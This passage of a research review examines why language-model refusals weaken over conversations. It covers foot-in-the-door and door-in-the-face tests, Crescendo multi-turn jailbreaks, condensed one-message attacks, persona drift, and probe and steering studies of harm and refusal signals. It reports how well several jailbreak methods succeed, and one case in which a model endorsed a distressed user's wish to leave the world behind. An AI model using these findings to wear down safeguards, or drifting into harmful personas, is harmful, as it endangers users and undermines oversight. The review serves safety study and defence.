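Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, made a similar edit in a safety setting. They put 50 questions from a public cybersecurity forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question could serve either defence or attack. In the edited versions, the user had already asked the same question twice, and the researchers wrote the assistant's two earlier replies so that both accepted the request or both refused it. They later repeated the test with 20 questions and five models, collecting three replies each time. The table gives the share of final replies that provided what the user asked for.

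| History | Main test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| None (asked directly) | 75.3% | 93.0% |
| Two acceptances | 81.0% | 90.0% |

The user's messages were the same in the refusal and acceptance versions, so the 23-point gap in the main test came from the assistant's replies. The refusals accounted for most of the gap. They lowered compliance in both tests, while the acceptances raised it slightly in the main test and not at all in the repeat. The models already answered most of these questions when asked directly, especially in the repeat, which left little room for an increase. A model could also reasonably answer many of the questions, so these results don't show how the edit would affect clearly harmful requests.

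In another test with 20 questions, compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after the assistant had helped with an unrelated password reset, and 77% after it had accepted the question itself. Compliance may have been higher after the password reset than after refusals because there were no earlier refusals to reduce it, rather than because the unrelated help encouraged it.

The invented refusals had almost no effect on plainly harmless questions, which the models still answered 397 times out of 400. This is some evidence that earlier refusals don't lead to later ones just by making the words of a refusal more probable. But the models may have been so likely to answer these questions that a modest increase in the probability of refusing didn't show.

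Editing the user's side of the conversation can give a model good reason to be more or less cautious. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested models on everyday advice, such as whether to cut tomatoes on a board that had earlier held raw chicken. In one experiment, they kept the final request the same but removed the earlier danger from the history, and all four models tested advised going ahead more often. A model that becomes less cautious during a conversation may therefore be responding correctly to new information.

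### Small and large requests in people

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how one request affects people's response to the next. In *Compliance without pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser found that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one later. Making the small request first became known as the foot-in-the-door technique. A common explanation is that people who help once come to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly.

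The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order of the requests. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) first made a large request that they expected people to refuse, then a smaller one. Half of the participants agreed to the smaller request, compared with 16.7% of those who received only that request. The effect depended on participants refusing the first request themselves and on the same person making both requests, so that the second looked like a concession.

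Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) reproduced the door-in-the-face effect in a preregistered direct replication. But the usual effect is much smaller than the original one. O'Keefe and Hale's 2001 meta-analysis found an odds ratio of 1.46, compared with 5 from the 1975 percentages. That would raise agreement from 16.7% to only about 23%. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) reviewed experiments on both techniques and found small average effects for the foot-in-the-door as well.

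Consistency with one's own earlier behaviour can explain the foot-in-the-door effect but not the door-in-the-face effect, in which people agree to a second request after refusing the first. Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. They have proposed that people feel they should return the other person's concession, feel guilty about refusing, or find the second request small by comparison.

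### The door-in-the-face with language models

Jordan (2026) tried the technique on nine models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The 60 test questions each asked for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Before some questions, the user demanded a ranking of every such institution and asked the model to call it objectively correct. The models usually refused that demand, at least in part. For comparison, Jordan also asked the test questions directly and after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The table gives the share of test questions each model answered.

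| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
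| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique made four of the Anthropic models more willing to comply and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less willing. The other two models showed no clear change. All nine received the same user messages, so the wording of those messages can't by itself explain why the effect differed between models.

Adding a harmless exchange before the request lowered compliance in every model. This is further evidence against the idea that friendly conversation weakens refusals by itself. Perhaps the factual first answer led the models to keep acting as a neutral source of information, which would make them less willing to offer an opinion.

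Jordan also had the models first refuse a large request on an unrelated subject. All nine then answered the test questions 0.7 to 22.8 points less often than after refusing the related request, so part of the effect came from the user asking for less of the same thing. The effect of the refusal itself varied more between models. Compared with asking directly, an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer and five other models significantly less willing.

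Jordan thinks a plausible explanation is that a model continues the policy it stated in its last reply. A model that has refused to present a ranking as objective fact can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter version.

The results for other kinds of request fit this explanation. Jordan took requests that each model sometimes refused from publicly available safety tests. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly. The technique seems to be a poor way to obtain harmful instructions, at least from these models.

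### Earlier help and later compliance

Meincke and colleagues included a version of the foot-in-the-door technique in their persuasion study, in which the final request was for help making a regulated drug. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average across all seven principles of persuasion. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came when the model had first answered a milder request of the same kind. Appeals to liking, such as praise, raised compliance only from 19% to 26%. The researchers warn against ranking the principles by these figures, because the effects varied greatly with the wording used for each principle.

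The foot-in-the-door result fits the consistency explanation, but it also fits others. In the researchers' published example, the comparison is a direct request with no earlier exchange, so the first answer supplied related vocabulary and information as well as an example of compliance. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned to be consistent from human writing, in which people often follow through on their commitments. In-context learning could produce the same result even if models had not learned this pattern.

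Earlier help can also make a model less willing to comply. Yang and colleagues wrote dialogues in which the assistant had already helped with a cybersecurity task in stages, then had the user ask for a further version. The models complied 57.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% when they received the original request directly. Compliance fell in six of the eight models, and the drop was larger when the test was repeated.

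The history may have helped some models recognise that the separate requests had a harmful purpose when combined. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that still complied. But compliance with harmless tasks also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, so recognising a harmful purpose can't fully explain the change. This comparison is also less exact than the one with invented acceptances and refusals, because the final message differed from the direct request.

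### Consistency or shared wording

These experiments give stronger evidence that models stay consistent with the assistant's earlier replies than that they match the user's words. When Yang and colleagues changed only the assistant's replies, compliance changed by 23 points. When Jordan gave nine models the same user messages, compliance rose in some and fell in others. But consistency alone can't explain why an unrelated refusal made Opus 5 more willing to comply.

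In people, consistency involves remembering one's own actions. The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment had not written the earlier replies, so they were consistent only with a transcript that attributed those replies to the assistant. This makes the effect hard to distinguish from in-context learning. Priming could also contribute, because an acceptance shares more wording with an answer than a refusal does.

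None of these experiments varied whether the assistant used the user's terms while keeping its decisions the same. They show that earlier decisions can matter, but they can't rule out an additional effect of entrainment.

Wording could also determine which earlier decisions seem to apply. Maya's assistant refused at turn 1 to summarise "Tom's private messages". If she repeated that request at turn 20, the refusal would still be in the transcript and might make another one more likely. If she called the messages "the shared notes" instead, her request might not seem to fall under that refusal, just as a single opinion did not seem to fall under the refusal to rank every agency. The new name would then weaken the influence of the earlier refusal even if the assistant never adopted it.

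### When the whole attack fits in one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues found in *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) that multi-turn attacks on models from 2024 often still work when condensed into one message. In a single message, the assistant can't adopt the user's terms over several turns, grant a smaller request first or gradually drift out of character, so none of these is necessary for such attacks to succeed. Priming and framing remain possible explanations because both can work through the user's text alone.

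Turn-taking may still have an effect, because an attack may succeed in one way as a conversation and in another as a single message. The conversations that Ha and colleagues condensed had already succeeded as attacks, so the user messages were probably unusually effective. The finding may therefore not apply to the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, where the simulated user only persisted. A tendency to stay consistent could even operate within a single long reply, because a model writes each sentence with access to its earlier ones.

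Deng and colleagues tested 16 models by combining all the user's messages from each everyday conversation into one request. This made little difference on average, lowering the share of conversations that the models handled safely by 1.2 percentage points. The share rose in seven models and fell in nine. Individual models changed more, with Gemini 3.5 Flash gaining 6.5 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash losing 9.4.

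## Measurements of refusal and harm signals inside models

When a model answers a harmful request at turn 20, it may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and answer anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the reply alone, but with open-weight models they can try to find out by recording the numbers the model computes as it generates each word.

The competing explanations predict different measurements. If shared wording frames the request as ordinary, the model's internal harm signal should fade. If the model has instead inferred that the assistant in this transcript complies, or has moved away from its trained character, the harm signal can persist while the tendency to refuse weakens.

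### How researchers read a signal

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). Researchers often look for a concept such as harm by comparing average activations. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write this difference of means as

v = normalize[(1/|D⁺|) Σ_{x∈D⁺} h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ_{x∈D⁻} h(x)]

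Here D⁺ is a set of harmful prompts, D⁻ is a set of harmless ones, and h(x) denotes the activations for prompt x at a chosen layer and token. Normalising gives v a length of 1. The vector v points from the average activations for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones.

The reading for a new prompt is the projection of its activations onto v, which is how far they extend in that direction. Suppose a model had only two activations, and harmful prompts averaged (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then v would be (1, 0), and a prompt with activations (3, 5) would have a reading of 3. The second activation doesn't affect the reading because its average is the same in both groups.

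A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations for the same purpose. Probes and directions can both pick up anything that differs between the two sets of examples, such as their topics. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and found that the two groups' probe scores overlapped, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocked more harmless ones.

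Measuring a signal in a model's activations shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the signal's direction to its activations, or they remove that direction, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing what they called the refusal direction largely disabled refusals of harmful instructions, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different types of refusal, but these share a large common component, and removing that component still suppressed refusals broadly.

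Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent how harmful a request seems separately from the refusal direction. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. After the markers, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When a model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations could therefore group with those for harmful instructions at the first position and with those for accepted instructions at the second.

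The researchers then asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the possible answers. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer for a harmless instruction from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

A reader of the online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the words of a refusal more likely. If so, priming could also explain a fall in the refusal reading, since it too changes the probability of words.

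Chua and colleagues measured refusal and harm signals during three kinds of successful single-message attack, before the model's reply and over its first 32 tokens. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of attack | Harm before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request | Low | High | High |
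| Request disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona attacks left the harm signal in place and suppressed refusal, as the persona explanation predicts. Rewritten requests lowered the harm signal, as the framing explanation predicts. So a refusal can fail in either way within a single message. The rewritten requests also succeeded despite a high refusal reading, so a high reading doesn't guarantee a refusal.

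Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the two signals rose together on harmful requests. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7. The gap between the signals may therefore matter in practice, but the training also taught the models to write refusals, which could account for part of the improvement.

### One reply with more and less history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that escalates gradually. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with circuit breakers, extra training that interrupts harmful output. In automated runs on ten harmful goals, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the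 average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%.

For the internal measurements, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand. They trained probes on the tokens of 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign replies from single-turn exchanges, and the probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. They then had the models process the last message and harmful reply of each attack, first alone and then with more and more of the preceding turns.

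The probes tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation, even though the reply's text never changed. The sharpest drop usually came when they added just one earlier turn. With the whole conversation included, the reply's activations were closer to those of benign replies than to those of harmful ones.

The framing explanation predicts this pattern. Only the history changed, so the history must have caused the readings to fall. This does not show whether the lower readings caused the models to comply. Testing that would require raising the readings again to see if refusals returned.

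Part of the large first drop could also come simply from restoring a normal context. The last message in such a conversation often refers back to earlier ones and makes little sense alone. In the two attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted, the activations for the last turn alone formed a separate cluster, and including an earlier turn moved them towards the benign examples.

The researchers also put the entire history into a single user message, without the markers that show where the assistant speaks, and the readings were nearly identical. This counts against explanations of the fading harm signal that depend on who said what, such as consistency with the assistant's own replies or a pact with a particular partner. However, the model could have inferred from the writing style which passages were the assistant's replies.

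Bullwinkel and colleagues hid the assistant's earlier replies while the model processed the last one. In some conversations, the probes then classed more of the final reply as harmful. Little changed in others, where the researchers suspect the user's messages mattered most. Hiding a reply removes its facts and concessions as well as any wording it borrowed from the user, so even the larger effects can't be attributed to entrainment. Replacing the history with a direct harmful request consistently raised the harm readings.

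This evidence is limited to five conversations with two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect some other difference between single-turn exchanges and long conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn data, so part of the apparent fading could be probe error.

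A probe's output may not mean the same thing later in a conversation, even if the probe works well at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a few turns on a topic such as the model's supposed consciousness, the separation reversed for questions on that topic but stayed roughly the same for basic science. The reversal also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation written by a different model, but it was much weaker when the context was a science-fiction story presented as a story. Lampinen and colleagues think the conversation may cue the model to play a role, which is closer to the persona explanation than to simple repetition of words.

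### Harm signals as an attack proceeds

In a larger study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) reached an apparently opposite result. They used three attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and read activations around the end of the user's messages instead of in the replies. To limit the influence of topic, they derived their directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics.

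Husieva and Alvarez used AUROC to measure how well a direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a higher reading along that direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly for two of the three attack methods. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

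They also compared four ways of presenting a conversation:

- the full history
- the latest message alone
- the direct request after harmless filler turns that matched the attack's length
- the whole conversation combined into one user message

The full history gave the best separation, which suggests that length alone wasn't responsible. But the filler version's final message also differed from the attack's, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the history. Combining everything into one message generally reduced the separation, whereas it had made almost no difference to Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements.

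The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the tokens of a harmful reply, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the model's activations before it replied. Bullwinkel and colleagues also kept the last exchange fixed and added older turns before it, whereas Husieva and Alvarez followed each conversation as it progressed, so the messages changed. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may have been easier to classify because they stated the harmful aim more openly.

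AUROC depends only on how the probe's readings for harmful conversations rank against those for harmless ones, so it can rise while the readings themselves fall. In an invented example, early readings average 6 for harmful conversations and 4 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 2. Later the averages fall to 3 and 0, with standard deviations of 1. If the readings follow normal distributions, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.98. But a probe with a fixed threshold of 4.5 would classify 77% of the harmful conversations as harmful early on and only 7% later.

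The difference between reply tokens and user messages can't be the whole explanation, because Chua and colleagues found strong harm signals in replies too. But they used single-message attacks and a different method of reading the signal. To settle the matter, researchers would need to take the same readings in both user messages and replies within the same conversations.

The rise in AUROC is also weaker evidence of growing recognition of harm than it seems. It was strongest for directions that Husieva and Alvarez had derived from the final turns of attacks, so those directions would naturally work best on late turns. Their abstract reports the rise at the marker that ends the user's turn, but their methods take the harm reading from the token just before it.

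The last token of an instruction can be a poor place to measure harm signals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which token ended the instruction largely explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Long harmless conversations can also mislead a probe. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), sustained technical discussion can produce activations that resemble those of malicious planning.

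Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harm directions were only weakly related to what they call a refusal-related direction. They derived that direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so it tracks the outcome of a conversation rather than refusal itself. Because the relation is weak, the harm signal could persist while refusals weaken, as in-context learning or persona drift would require. But the weak relation doesn't show that refusals weakened, because the angle between two directions doesn't measure how far the activations moved along either one.

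### Movement away from refusal

In their study of state-dependent safety failures, Li and colleagues tracked the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B through a multi-turn jailbreak they designed. The reading in the final layer was 2.35 for the original harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

About 94% of the fall came at the first turn, although Li and colleagues describe it as a steady drift away from refusal. That turn also reworded the request and gave the model a role to play. The readings therefore fit a sudden change of framing or persona better than gradually converging wording or accumulating concessions. Measuring the same opening message without the role, or without the rewording, would help separate their effects.

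Li and colleagues did not measure a harm signal, so these readings alone can't distinguish framing from persona. A request that looks ordinary would also produce a low refusal reading. The researchers note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing naturally have low readings.

A model can also comply without a low refusal reading. Two other multi-turn methods left the reading clearly positive in the same model, yet they succeeded on 79% and 85.5% of the harmful requests, not far below the 89% that Li and colleagues achieved. Perhaps those attacks acted at a stage between the refusal signal and the reply.

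Li and colleagues also changed the conversation history while keeping the final query the same. Shuffling the earlier turns reduced compliance even though the words stayed the same. Priming by vocabulary alone can't easily explain this, but the drop might also occur because a shuffled conversation makes less sense. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening turn. In a separate test without the accumulated history, the attack still succeeded roughly 70% of the time, compared with 94% with the history.

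These edits show that the conversation history affects what the model does. Li and colleagues did not report the refusal reading for each edited version, so the link between that reading and the change in compliance is still only a correlation.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and answer on a related topic before each harmful request. The share of requests that triggered a refusal-related signal fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 89.5%. This tested a single exchange, not a long conversation, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence that ordinary cooperation does not weaken refusals much.

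### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and again as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average activations for its ordinary answers and for its fully role-played answers. A high reading means the model's activations resemble those of its default assistant character.

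The researchers then had three leading models play users with different backgrounds and interests. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. In coding and writing help, the assistant's readings fell slightly but stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far towards the role-playing end in all three models measured, even though the simulated users weren't attempting jailbreaks.

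Coding may be less of an exception in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long agentic coding sessions and reports persona drift, though it was substantial in only some of the models. The paper measured the models' behaviour rather than their activations, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Lu and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that drift is an accumulation of small movements. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A therapy conversation may therefore move a model away from its default mainly because the user's messages become more emotional.

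The conversation history could still affect the readings indirectly, since each user message responds to what the assistant said before. Researchers could test this by putting the same message at turn 2 and turn 15 and comparing the readings.

The influence of the latest message can also return a model to its usual behavior. In one example, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its reading returned to the normal range, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. This resembles the return to trained defaults that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw over a hundred rounds.

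### From persona to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant character correlates with harmful replies. In the first turn, they gave a model a role and an unrelated question. In the second, they asked a harmful question. They paired each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions.

Models that were further from the default assistant persona after the first turn gave more harmful replies in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The role also mattered, since models playing a "demon" gave more harmful replies than models playing an "angel", though both roles were about equally far from the default. This evidence is correlational and comes from assigned roles, so it doesn't show that a slow drift during a therapy conversation has the same effect.

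The researchers obtained causal evidence with a method called activation capping, which stops the reading from falling below a set minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current reading, and τ is the minimum reading. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the formula adds 2 units of v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is already above 5, nothing changes.

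Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers tried many settings and chose one that did well on these tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed a few long conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, Llama's original replies had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its replies identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

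These interventions favour the persona explanation, at least for role-playing attacks and some emotional conversations. They don't show whether the harm signal persisted, and capping often redirected a reply towards harmless advice instead of producing a refusal. They also don't show what moved the model away from its default, since either an assigned role or an unusual framing could do that.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested the link between persona and refusal more directly. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of the outputs were incoherent or otherwise defective, so only 42% counted as bypassing the refusal.

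Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this only undid the addition. Removing it two layers later brought them back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Adding the refusal direction back before layer 20 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at later layers raised them to between 43% and 66%.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal after it has computed one. If so, signs of harm, and even an early refusal signal, could remain inside the model while it complies. But they added the persona artificially to single-turn requests. Their compliant direction was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, so movement along it differs from the movement Lu and colleagues observed in conversation.

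### Reading wording and refusals together

None of these studies measured how much of the user's wording an assistant had adopted. Researchers could study this with two copies of Maya's conversation, one where the assistant says "the shared notes" and one where it says "the March file". They would measure the harm signal at the end of her request for "Tom's private messages" and the refusal signal after the closing markers.

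If the adopted label weakens refusals through framing, the harm reading should be lower in the first copy than in the second. If the readings match but the first copy still refuses less, something other than a change in recognised harm must be responsible. If the first copy's reading is lower, researchers could steer it up to the second copy's level and see whether refusals recover. They would have to stop at that level, because steering far enough along the harm direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests.
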